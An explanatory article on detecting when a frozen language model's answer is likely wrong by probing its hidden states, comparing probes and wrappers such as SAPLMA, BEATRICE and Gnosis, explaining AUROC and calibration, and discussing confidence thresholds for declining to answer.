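# Reading a Frozen Language Model's Uncertainty from Its Internal States, and Refusing on That Basis

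## How a frozen model's uncertainty is read and used to refuse

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chatbots built on these models write false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, as fluently as true ones. One way to catch hallucinations is to train a small classifier on the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. The classifier can often estimate how likely the answer is to be right. If that likelihood is low, the surrounding software can withhold the answer and print "I don't know" instead. Refusal here means declining because the answer is probably wrong or the question cannot be answered, not because the request is harmful.

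### One forward pass

A model first splits its input into tokens, pieces of text that may be whole words or fragments. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK" split into D/EEP/SEE/K, which helps explain why some models miscount the Ds in it.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Its attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, using weights that set how much each of them counts. Its feed-forward step then transforms the list at each position separately. The layer adds both results to what was already there. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, write the operation for one token at one layer as:

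new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

The hidden state is the list of numbers the model holds for one token at one layer. Each layer adds its output to the previous layer's hidden state, so researchers also call the running total the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The software picks a token (always the most probable one, under "greedy decoding"), appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass. By the end of the answer, the computer has produced every number that a detector needs, so reading them takes little extra computation. Some rival methods instead have the model answer the same question ten more times and compare the results.

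Next-token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is, which is not quite the same as how sure the model is of the answer. A correct answer with five natural phrasings splits its probability among them, while a popular misconception with one stock phrasing can get a very high probability. Later training can also distort the probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for its model GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities closely matched the share of right answers, but afterwards the match was worse.

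Detectors therefore draw on more than the output. Liu and colleagues record four kinds of signal:

- the hidden state at one middle layer;
- five figures from the next-token probabilities, among them the probability of the printed token, the spread of the whole distribution and the gap between the top two candidates;
- the size of each layer's additions, and how far each one pushes towards the printed token;
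- how concentrated or diffuse the attention is between the question and the answer.

### Why researchers leave the weights alone

A frozen model is a trained model whose weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay fixed while someone trains something else on top of it. Training a small classifier this way takes far less computation than retraining the model, doesn't change the model's other answers, and lets people remove the classifier later. Freezing also makes the results easier to interpret, because if the weights changed, a successful classifier might be detecting something that the new training had added.

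*You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) also gives some evidence on how well a judgment carries over to new material. It compares ways of judging whether a passage contains the answer to a question, using the model Qwen2.5-7B and four datasets with human labels. One method, LoRA, trains a small set of extra weights alongside the original ones. Its accuracy fell from 91% on the dataset it was trained on to 69% on the others. Another method uses a fixed direction in the frozen model's hidden states. Its accuracy fell less, from 82.5% to 80.2%.

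Luo and colleagues also trained a small network that edits the hidden states without changing any of the model's weights. It lost 16 points on new datasets, which weakens the argument for freezing. The simplicity of the fixed direction probably matters more than freezing does.

### Making a detector

First, the frozen model answers questions whose answers are known, and its answers are marked. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B answer each question once and a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, mark the result under three differently worded instructions. They kept only the answers on which all three marks agreed. When people re-marked 100 of these answers without seeing the labels, their marks matched 98 of the labels. The filter gives clean labels, but it discards the answers that are hardest to mark, which a deployed system will also encounter.

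The labels describe one model's answers. A different model will get different questions right, so it needs its own labels and its own detector.

Next comes the recording of internal states and the training of a classifier on them. A linear probe, the commonest kind, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts those weights until right answers tend to score high and wrong ones low. Luo and colleagues use an even simpler detector, with no training in the usual sense. For their question of whether a passage suffices, they average the hidden states of the sufficient cases, average those of the insufficient cases, and subtract:

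d = mean(h | sufficient) − mean(h | insufficient)

The score of a new case is the dot product of d with its hidden state h, which measures how far the case lies along the line from one group to the other.

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise chance patterns in its training examples, so its scores on those examples overstate how well it works on new ones. Researchers therefore hold some data back. For each dataset, Luo and colleagues computed the direction on 1,200 items, chose the layer and threshold on another 800, and reserved 2,000 more for the final test. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) adds another split, used only to certify error rates before the test.

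Fresh data also serves to calibrate the score, so that it matches how often answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers scored at 70% should be right. The standard technique, Platt scaling, converts raw scores into probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers.

What remains is a threshold, below which the system refuses. Luo and colleagues simply took the median score on their four datasets. That works because exactly half of their questions were answerable, and nobody running a public service knows the corresponding share for its users. A more general method starts from the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is better than refusing when

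p > L / (1 + L)

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, respectively. These are the three non-zero penalties in the experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

### Measuring a detector on 100 questions

An invented example shows how the usual measures relate to each other. A model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its detector gives each answer one of three scores.

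| Detector's score | Questions | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| 0.70 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 0.30 | 30 | 6 | 24 | 20% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Of the 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs here, the right answer scores higher in 1,728 and ties in 504, so the AUROC is (1,728 + 252) / 2,400, or about 0.83.

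*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines expected calibration error as the average gap between score and actual accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by group size. In the example, the detector is somewhat overconfident in all three groups, by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, so its expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.08.

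A detector can do perfectly on either measure and badly on the other. If it gives 60% to each of the 100 answers and 60 are right, its calibration error is zero. But every pair is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold either accepts or blocks all the answers, which makes the detector useless for refusal. A second detector might give 0.51 to every right answer and 0.49 to every wrong one. These scores are poor estimates of the probability that an answer is right, but a threshold of 0.50 separates right from wrong perfectly. Recalibration can correct the second detector's scores because they already rank the answers correctly, but it can't break the ties in the first.

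Three more quantities describe refusal. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Over-refusal is declining a question the model would have answered correctly. The table gives these for the original detector, along with the score when each wrong answer deducts 0, 1 or 3 points.

| Rule | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Over-refusals | Points, no penalty | Points, penalty 1 | Points, penalty 3 |
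|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 60% | 0 | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| Answer at 0.5 or above | 70% | 77% | 6 | 54 | 38 | 6 |
| Answer at 0.9 or above | 40% | 90% | 24 | 36 | 32 | 24 |

The AUROC is the same in every row because it does not depend on the threshold. An AUROC alone therefore does not show how many correct answers a user would lose. In this example, raising selective accuracy from 77% to 90% means refusing 18 more correct answers.

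Calibration matters when the threshold is calculated from the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 2, the system should answer only when the probability of being right is above 67%. The middle group has a score of 0.70, so the system answers all 30 questions in it. Only 60% of those answers are right, so the system loses 6 points on the group (18 − 24). With a calibrated score of 0.60, it would have refused all 30 questions.

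### Three reasons to decline

Refusing a question can be appropriate because the model lacks the fact needed to answer it. A typical example is a question about the birthday of a little-known person. The answer exists, and a search engine might find it.

Other questions are ambiguous or incomplete. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for this kind of refusal, gives the example of someone whose dog has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give the dog. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the question leaves out. The model can't work out the weight from what it knows about pharmacology, so the sensible reply is to ask for it.

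Some questions have no proper answer. Some are based on a false assumption, such as the question of which year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, when he won only one. Others are about something nobody knows yet, or about a matter of taste.

Kirichenko and colleagues use a finer division into six categories: unknown answers, false premises, facts that have changed since training, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. They note that the categories overlap. The distinctions matter for building a detector because a classifier trained on right and wrong answers to ordinary questions has no training examples of the other kinds. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) treats answerability as a property of the question, and confidence as a property of the question paired with a particular answer. Wagner finds that a single confidence threshold does not separate the two, so answerability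 may need a separate detector.

### Why models answer anyway

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation has two parts. During pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It can learn regular patterns such as spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a birthday that appears only once in the text gives it little to go on. They prove, for an idealised setting, that the error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong.

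Later training could in principle teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage it. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gives some. In the no-penalty column of the table above, answering every question also scores highest, however good the detector is.

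OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and declined 1. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and declined 52. The older model has slightly higher accuracy but made almost three times as many errors. Its selective accuracy, the share of attempted questions it got right, is 24%, against 46% for the newer model.

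In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a remedy on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in which the model answers twice and refuses if its answers disagree. Accuracy on SimpleQA fell for all four models. With a 1-point penalty for errors, the remedy raised all four scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28 per question. This is good evidence that accuracy scores make a useful remedy look harmful. It does not test the plausible further claim that optimizing for accuracy caused the models to guess.

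If models guess partly because scoring rewards it, a confident answer is weak evidence of what the network computed while producing it. Detectors that read the network's internal states might recover some of the missing information, and research on them addresses three questions. The first is whether a signal separates right answers from wrong ones on questions the detector has not seen. The second is what that signal measures. A high score could reflect the model's own assessment of its answer or merely how strongly it recalls something, or the detector may have learned which kinds of question usually go wrong, which an outsider could learn without access to those states. The third is whether the signal is accurate enough to decide when the model should refuse, since every threshold lets some errors through and rejects some correct answers.

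## The case that internal states show when an answer is wrong

Many researchers think that a model's internal states contain information about whether its answer is right, even when the model's output gives no sign, and that a small classifier can extract this information. The idea grew out of attempts to get models to judge their own answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters using two measures, P(True) and P(IK).

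### P(True) and P(IK)

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct. The model answers a question. The researchers then put the question and answer into a new prompt, ask whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False, and record the probability of (A). The method leaves the weights unchanged and uses only next-token probabilities, so it measures the model's output rather than its hidden states.

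With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50%, whatever the answer. Adding twenty examples improved its calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped on short-answer tasks. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each training question 30 times and used the share of correct answers as the target. They added a small output layer and trained the model to predict that share from the last token of the question. This training changed all of the model's weights as well as the new layer, so P(IK) is not a probe on a frozen model, and some of its success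 may come from abilities that the training added.

After training on trivia questions from TriviaQA, the largest model's P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On other tasks, the AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic, 0.687 for writing Python functions, 0.624 for maths word problems and 0.606 for LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. P(IK) was low for nearly every LAMBADA question. Adding arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA questions to the training data raised the AUROC on maths word problems to 0.752, though the training data still included no such problems. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question, even though its training questions had come without documents, which suggests that the score reflects more than the subject of the question.

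### SAPLMA, a probe on a frozen model

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, did not change the model's weights. They argued that to predict the next words well, a model must have some internal record of whether the last sentence was true. For example, after writing "The sun orbits the Earth", a model is likely to add that this is an old misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to go on to the other planets.

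Such a record wouldn't stop the model from writing the false sentence, because the model can't take back a token it has written. Pluto was once the smallest planet, so "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural way to begin a sentence, but few true sentences begin that way. GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest dwarf planet.

Azaria and Mitchell built a detector called SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), a small neural network that takes the hidden state at the end of a sentence and outputs the probability that the sentence is true. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, making most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained the detector on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not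 succeed by memorising facts about the test topic.

Half of the statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. SAPLMA averaged 71% on the model OPT-6.7b and 83% on LLaMA 2 7B, each at the best of five layers. The same classifier trained on sentence representations from BERT, an older language model, averaged 54%, so the wording of the statements revealed little about whether they were true. OPT also averaged 54% when it was given a few labelled examples and asked directly whether each statement was true.

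The detector also did better than sentence probability. OPT gave "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", largely because the false sentence is shorter and uses more common words. SAPLMA scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.90.

The model read all of these statements, but a detector used for refusal has to judge text that the model writes. SAPLMA did much worse on such text. On 245 sentences written by OPT, its accuracy was 60% at the layer that had worked best on the earlier statements and 64% at the best layer. Much of the drop in accuracy came from the threshold, since the detector labelled about 70% of the sentences true when fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71% at the best layer. The scores still ranked the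 sentences moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but they were no longer calibrated.

### BEATRICE

The most thorough recent test uses BEATRICE, a detector Liu and colleagues built on the frozen model Qwen3.5-9B. BEATRICE uses the four kinds of signal listed earlier at every token of the question and the answer, whereas SAPLMA uses one hidden state per sentence. In the table, h is the hidden state, p is the probability distribution over the next token, and v is the token the model printed.

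| Signal | Numbers recorded for each token |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | h at layer 17 |
| Token probabilities | p(v), −log p(v), H(p), the highest probability p₁, and p₁ − p₂ |
| Layer contributions | ‖g‖ and Δ(g) = ⟨U(v), N(h + g) − N(h)⟩ for each attention or feed-forward output g |
| Attention | H(a′) and Σa for each attention head |

H is entropy, −Σ p(w) log p(w), which measures how spread out the probabilities are, and p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. In the third row, g is one layer's addition to the hidden state, and ‖g‖ is its size. N is the model's final normalisation step, and U(v) is the list of numbers the model uses to score token v, so Δ(g) measures how far g raises or lowers the score of the printed token. In the last row, a is the set of attention weights from an answer token to the question, and a′ is a rescaled to sum to 1. Σa is the share of the token's attention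 that goes to the question, and H(a′) measures how widely that attention is spread across the question's words. Question tokens get matching figures for the attention they receive.

Liu and colleagues trained a small network, called an encoder, for each of the 15 possible combinations of the four signals. They then added encoders to the detector one at a time, each time choosing the one that most raised the AUROC on validation data, and stopped when the best addition gained less than 0.0005. This left three encoders, each using the hidden state and one or two of the other signals. A final small network merges their outputs. The detector has 3.1 million parameters in total, a tiny fraction of the language model's size.

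Liu and colleagues trained the detector on 30,000 questions from MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. These "multi-hop" questions require the model to combine facts, for example to find the birthplace of a film's director. They tested the detector on new questions from those sets and on three sets of single-fact questions, PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which they had not used in training or design. In the closed-book version of the test, the model answered from memory, without documents. The table gives the AUROC for BEATRICE and some competing methods, with the model's own accuracy in the last row.

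| Method | Multi-hop sets | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEATRICE | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Encoder using the hidden state only | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.795 | 0.859 |
| SAPLMA | 0.795 | 0.889 | 0.785 | 0.843 |
| SelfCheckGPT (extra answers) | 0.805 | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.901 |
| Bayesian semantic entropy (extra answers) | 0.801 | 0.884 | 0.758 | 0.921 |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | 0.831 | 0.849 | 0.771 | 0.765 |
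| Word-frequency text classifier | 0.785 | 0.774 | 0.676 | 0.643 |
| *Share of questions Qwen got right* | *29%* | *22%* | *43%* | *71%* |

BEATRICE beat every other method that needs only one forward pass. Its advantage was less clear against SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, which compare ten extra answers to each question. Its lead over the best sampling method was statistically significant on the multi-hop sets but not on PopQA or Natural Questions, and on TriviaQA sampling did better by 0.046. On unfamiliar closed-book questions, then, BEATRICE roughly matched sampling with much less computation.

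When the prompt included supporting passages, BEATRICE scored between 0.896 and 0.948, and its lead over the next best method was significant on all four tests. Liu and colleagues also ran a harder test that used passages from a real search system and kept the questions on which their automated judges disagreed. On 3,000 questions from all six datasets, BEATRICE scored 0.891 and the next best method 0.852, so its results don't depend on removing the answers that were hard to mark.

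Sampling can also fail badly on a different model. Liu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, including training, on Gemma 4 E4B. BEATRICE came first in five of eight comparisons and was at most 0.014 behind in the others. The sampling methods fell to chance or below in most comparisons, because Gemma often repeated the same refusal or wrong answer. For two thirds of the questions, all its samples amounted to a single answer.

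The text classifiers test whether a detector needs internal states. They were trained on the same examples as BEATRICE, but their only input was the text of the question and answer. The better one, e5-base, is a small language model with 110 million parameters. It scored within 0.008 of BEATRICE on the multi-hop sets, so for questions like those in training, the internal states added almost nothing to what a classifier could learn from the text.

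On the unseen sets, e5-base fell behind by 0.043 to 0.109. The gap was much larger when the prompt included passages. In that setting, e5-base scored 0.900 on the multi-hop sets but only 0.620 on Natural Questions and 0.637 on TriviaQA, where BEATRICE scored 0.896 and 0.930. Liu and colleagues think the text classifiers had partly learned links between an answer's form and its correctness that held only in the training sets. The result is good evidence that hidden states contain something more general than those links. But all six sets consist of short factual questions, so the test shows transfer between kinds of factual question and does not cover other kinds of task, where other detectors have failed.

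Most of the useful information came from the hidden state. Adding the other three signals raised closed-book AUROC by only 0.007 to 0.021. Within the hidden state, the information came mainly from the answer tokens. When Liu and colleagues blanked out the question tokens and retrained the detector, AUROC barely changed, and it rose slightly on two of the unseen sets. Blanking out the answer tokens lowered AUROC by up to 0.032. The detector may still use the question, because attention has already carried information from the question into the hidden states of the answer.

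Liu and colleagues also use the detector to decide when to look something up. If an answer scores too low, the software retrieves documents and asks the model again. One question was which gemstone the title of Wilkie Collins's novel *The Moonstone* refers to. The model first answered "Moonstone", which scored 0.57, below the acceptance threshold. After retrieval it answered "Diamond", which is correct and scored 0.90.

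### A single dominant direction

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that the difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers is simple enough to find without a complex classifier. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets containing both factual and hallucinated replies. In this paired-example design, the models read prepared replies instead of writing their own.

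For each model and dataset, Lee and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of the factual replies from that of the hallucinated ones to get a direction, δ, as Luo and colleagues did with sufficient and insufficient passages. Scoring each reply by its position along δ, a single number, gave an average AUROC of 0.834, while a linear probe on the full hidden state gave 0.952. Removing δ from the hidden states lowered the detection AUROC to 0.499, no better than guessing.

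Much of the fall to chance follows from the mathematics. Once two groups have the same average, the best-fitting logistic regression gives every feature a weight of zero, so a linear probe has to fail regardless of the data. The score of 0.834 is more informative because it shows that one direction out of roughly 4,000 provides most of the separation, even though that direction accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the hidden states.

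Much of the remaining gap, from 0.834 to 0.952, comes from the way the numbers in a hidden state vary together. A method that estimates and corrects for this variation reached 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap. Replacing the linear probe with a neural network changed AUROC by no more than 0.002, and none of twelve more elaborate designs did better. The signal was present across a band of neighbouring layers and across many of the numbers within each one. In a wider test of 25 models, AUROC rose with model size, from about 0.86–0.91 for models under 2 billion parameters to nearly 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

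A large average difference could come from something trivial, such as hallucinated replies being longer, but length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.610. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues altered the hidden states while the model answered TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Pushing the states further along δ made the model less truthful, and removing δ made it more truthful. These results link δ to truthfulness more convincingly than the detection scores do, at least on that test.

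The finding doesn't carry over to text that a model writes itself. In a small trial with 817 answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction from the prepared replies gave an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The direction that did separate the generated answers was almost at right angles to it, and the directions for different datasets were nearly at right angles to each other. BEATRICE shows that a detector trained on a model's own answers can work on them, but there is no reason to assume that it uses the δ that Lee and colleagues measured.

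### The path across layers

Most probes take the hidden state at one layer, as a snapshot. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, instead follow how the answer forms from the first layer to the last. They record the feed-forward output m of each layer at the final token of the prompt, just before the model answers, and keep a running total s. The successive totals form a path, which they describe with eleven measurements at each layer. Two of them are:

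coherence at layer k = ‖s_k‖ / (‖m_1‖ + … + ‖m_k‖)

alignment with the endpoint = cos(s_k, s_final)

Coherence is 1 if all the layers so far have pushed in the same direction, and close to 0 if they have mostly cancelled each other out. Alignment measures how closely the running total already points towards its final position. A linear classifier combines these measurements with the probability the model gives its chosen answer.

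Eusebi and colleagues tested nine models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on five sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. They scored each method by the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every level of coverage. Their classifier did better than the answer's probability alone in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were largest where the probability was least useful. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the average error rate fell from 50.5% to 28.7%. The path measurements alone still did better than the probability in 35 combinations.

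Qwen2.5-14B gave about 97% probability to each of its answers to two MMLU questions, one right and one wrong. In the first third of the layers, the running total was already pointing unusually close to its final direction for the wrong answer, but not for the right one. Two answers with the same probability can therefore develop quite differently across the layers, although a single pair can't show that early settling is a general sign of error.

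The results suggest that the signs of error vary by dataset. In a dataset of document summaries, one of the main signs was an unusually large change in the hidden state in the last quarter of the layers. In a reading-comprehension dataset, the hidden state's path through the layers tended to drift sideways around the middle. Eusebi and colleagues had to fit a new classifier for each model and task, and when they tested on a dataset left out of training, only some combinations predicted errors better than the answer's probability did. A conventional probe on the full hidden states also did better than the path measurements in many cases. The path measurements are easier to interpret, but they leave out some of the information in the hidden states.

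### Right answers that the model doesn't give

So far the evidence concerns whether a given answer is wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, make a stronger claim, that hidden states can point to the right answer when the model's output does not. They call this hidden knowledge. For a given question, they measure knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks the possible answers:

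K = pairs in which the right answer scores above the wrong one / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

A model has hidden knowledge if a score that uses its internal states gives a higher K, averaged over many questions, than any score based on its output. Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then compared a linear probe with P(True), the answer's probability and its length-adjusted probability.

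The probe had the highest K for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% above that of the best output-based score, with the gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best output-based score, so asking a model about an answer recovers some information that its answering probabilities lack.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. One of these questions asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses". The two acceptable answers and four wrong ones formed eight pairs of one acceptable and one wrong answer. Ranking by the answer's probability put three pairs in the right order, ranking by P(True) put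 five, and the probe put all eight.

The probe's scores, however, were 0.465 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.080 for "Volvo", so a system that accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would have rejected both. A probe that ranks the answers to one question well may not provide a threshold that is useful across questions.

Hidden knowledge is also hard to turn into better answers. When Gekhman and colleagues chose the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer.

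Another possible explanation is that the probe learned only to recognise probable answers, since each correct example in its training data was the model's most probable answer, while the wrong ones were sampled at random. But the probe also ranked first some answers that the model never produced and gave very little probability, which counts against this explanation.

### What the prediction could rest on

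Ranking answers to the same question also rules out the possibility, raised by Kadavath and colleagues about P(IK), that a model trained to predict its own success might learn how hard a question is for models in general rather than whether it can answer the question itself. A probe that measured only difficulty would give all six answers to the Volvo question the same score. Most detector studies compare answers to different questions, so they can't exclude difficulty this way. Gekhman and colleagues add that success at labelling single statements may come from a representation of uncertainty, since a model can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one.

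BEATRICE's attention signal can predict correctness without measuring truth. Liu and colleagues found that it favours answers that appear word for word in the supplied passage, which usually helps when the passages are good. But when a wrong answer appeared in the passage and the signal changed the detector's decision, the change was almost always a mistake. They call their results predictive rather than mechanistic, meaning that the experiments found usable evidence in the hidden states but did not establish how the model produces it. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show whether a detector measures the model's self-assessment or the strength of its recall.

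## The case that a wrapper can give a frozen model self-assessment

Some developers make the stronger claim that a trained module around a frozen model can give it a form of self-assessment. Such a module, or wrapper, is usually much larger than a probe and takes in more of the model's computation. A read-only wrapper, such as BEATRICE, outputs a score that other software uses to decide whether to show the answer. A write-back wrapper feeds its reading into the model's layers, so that the model itself writes either an answer or a refusal.

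### Gnosis, a read-only wrapper

Ghasemabadi and Niu introduced Gnosis, a read-only wrapper with about 5 million parameters, in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025). They call it a "self-awareness mechanism". It covers the whole answer, while most probes use the hidden state of a single token.

That creates a problem of size. An answer to a maths problem can run to thousands of tokens, and an attention map has an entry for every pair of tokens. At 10,000 tokens, each attention head produces a map with 100 million entries. Gnosis first shrinks everything to a fixed size:

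1. It takes the last layer's hidden state at every token of the question and answer, and pools neighbouring positions until 192 remain.
2. It takes the attention maps from one layer in five and shrinks each to a grid of 256 by 256.
3. A small network looks for patterns among neighbouring positions in the pooled hidden states, then compares all the positions with each other and compresses the result into a single list of numbers.
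4. Another network summarises each attention map. It uses learned image features and fixed statistics, such as how widely the attention spreads and how much of it stays on nearby tokens. It then combines the summaries across layers and heads.
5. A final network merges the two results and outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

Gnosis's running time hardly depends on the length of the answer, because its inputs have a fixed size. It took 25 milliseconds both for answers of up to 12,000 tokens and for answers of up to 24,000. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained to score the quality of replies, took 930 milliseconds at the shorter length and 2,465 at the longer.

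Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate Gnosis wrapper for each of five language models. Each model answered about 14,000 competition maths problems twice and 40,000 TriviaQA questions once. A program labelled the responses by comparing their final answers with the reference answers, so no one had to label them by hand. For the largest model, gpt-oss-20B, generating the data and training the wrapper took about 12 hours on two graphics processors and cost about $25.

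The table gives AUROC for answers by Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest of the five models. The training data included maths and TriviaQA questions, but the test used new ones. Only MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions in 14 subjects, was outside the training domains.

| Method | Maths | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Gnosis, hidden states only | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
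| Gnosis, attention only | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Probe on the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Spread of next-token probabilities (no training) | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Skywork 8B reward model | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Gnosis did better than the final-token probe on all three tests and was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.09 to 0.11, against 0.19 to 0.23 for the probe. Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude that signs of correctness appear throughout an answer, not just at its end. A simpler variant, which averages the hidden states over the whole answer and feeds the result to a small network, reached only 0.82 on maths. The detector therefore needs to learn how the states change along the answer, as well as have access to every token.

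The final-token probe may be a weak baseline, though. On MMLU-Pro it did worse than the spread of the next-token probabilities, which needs no training. SAPLMA, which also uses a single token, was only 0.031 behind BEATRICE on TriviaQA. Those tests used a different, larger language model, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a gap of 0.16 still looks unusually wide beside them.

Results against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read each question and answer and scored the answer, were mixed. Gemini did better on Qwen3 1.7B's TriviaQA answers (0.90 to 0.87) and on gpt-oss-20B's maths (0.92 to 0.85) and MMLU-Pro answers (0.78 to 0.75). Gnosis did better in most of the other comparisons. Gnosis had trained on labelled answers from these particular language models, while Gemini and the reward model had not, so Gnosis's advantage could come from the labels as well as from the internal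 states.

Ghasemabadi and Niu discarded every output without a valid final answer, in both training and testing. This removed 7% of Qwen3 1.7B's maths outputs and 11% of its TriviaQA outputs. It also removed 36% of Qwen3 8B's maths outputs, so that model's AUROC of 0.97 on maths covers less than two thirds of the problems. Empty outputs can be recognised without a detector, but the filter also removes cases in which the model declined to answer, and the results don't show how Gnosis would score those.

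Gnosis also works on unfinished answers, although it was trained only on complete ones. On maths and TriviaQA, it came close to its best accuracy after the first 40% of the text. Software could therefore stop a failing attempt early or pass the question to a stronger model. The first 40% of a maths solution mostly comes before the final answer, so Gnosis can't be relying mainly on a check of that answer at that point. It may be detecting that the reasoning has gone wrong, or that the problem is too hard for the model.

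### Judging a larger model

Ghasemabadi and Niu also used the Gnosis trained on Qwen3 1.7B to judge answers by larger models in the same family, without training it further. On maths answers from the 4B model, it reached an AUROC of 0.93, against 0.96 for a Gnosis trained on that model's own states. On TriviaQA, the corresponding scores were 0.86 and 0.89 for the 4B model's answers, and 0.84 and 0.86 for the 8B model's. On MMLU-Pro, the scores differed by 0.01 for the 4B model and were equal for the 8B model.

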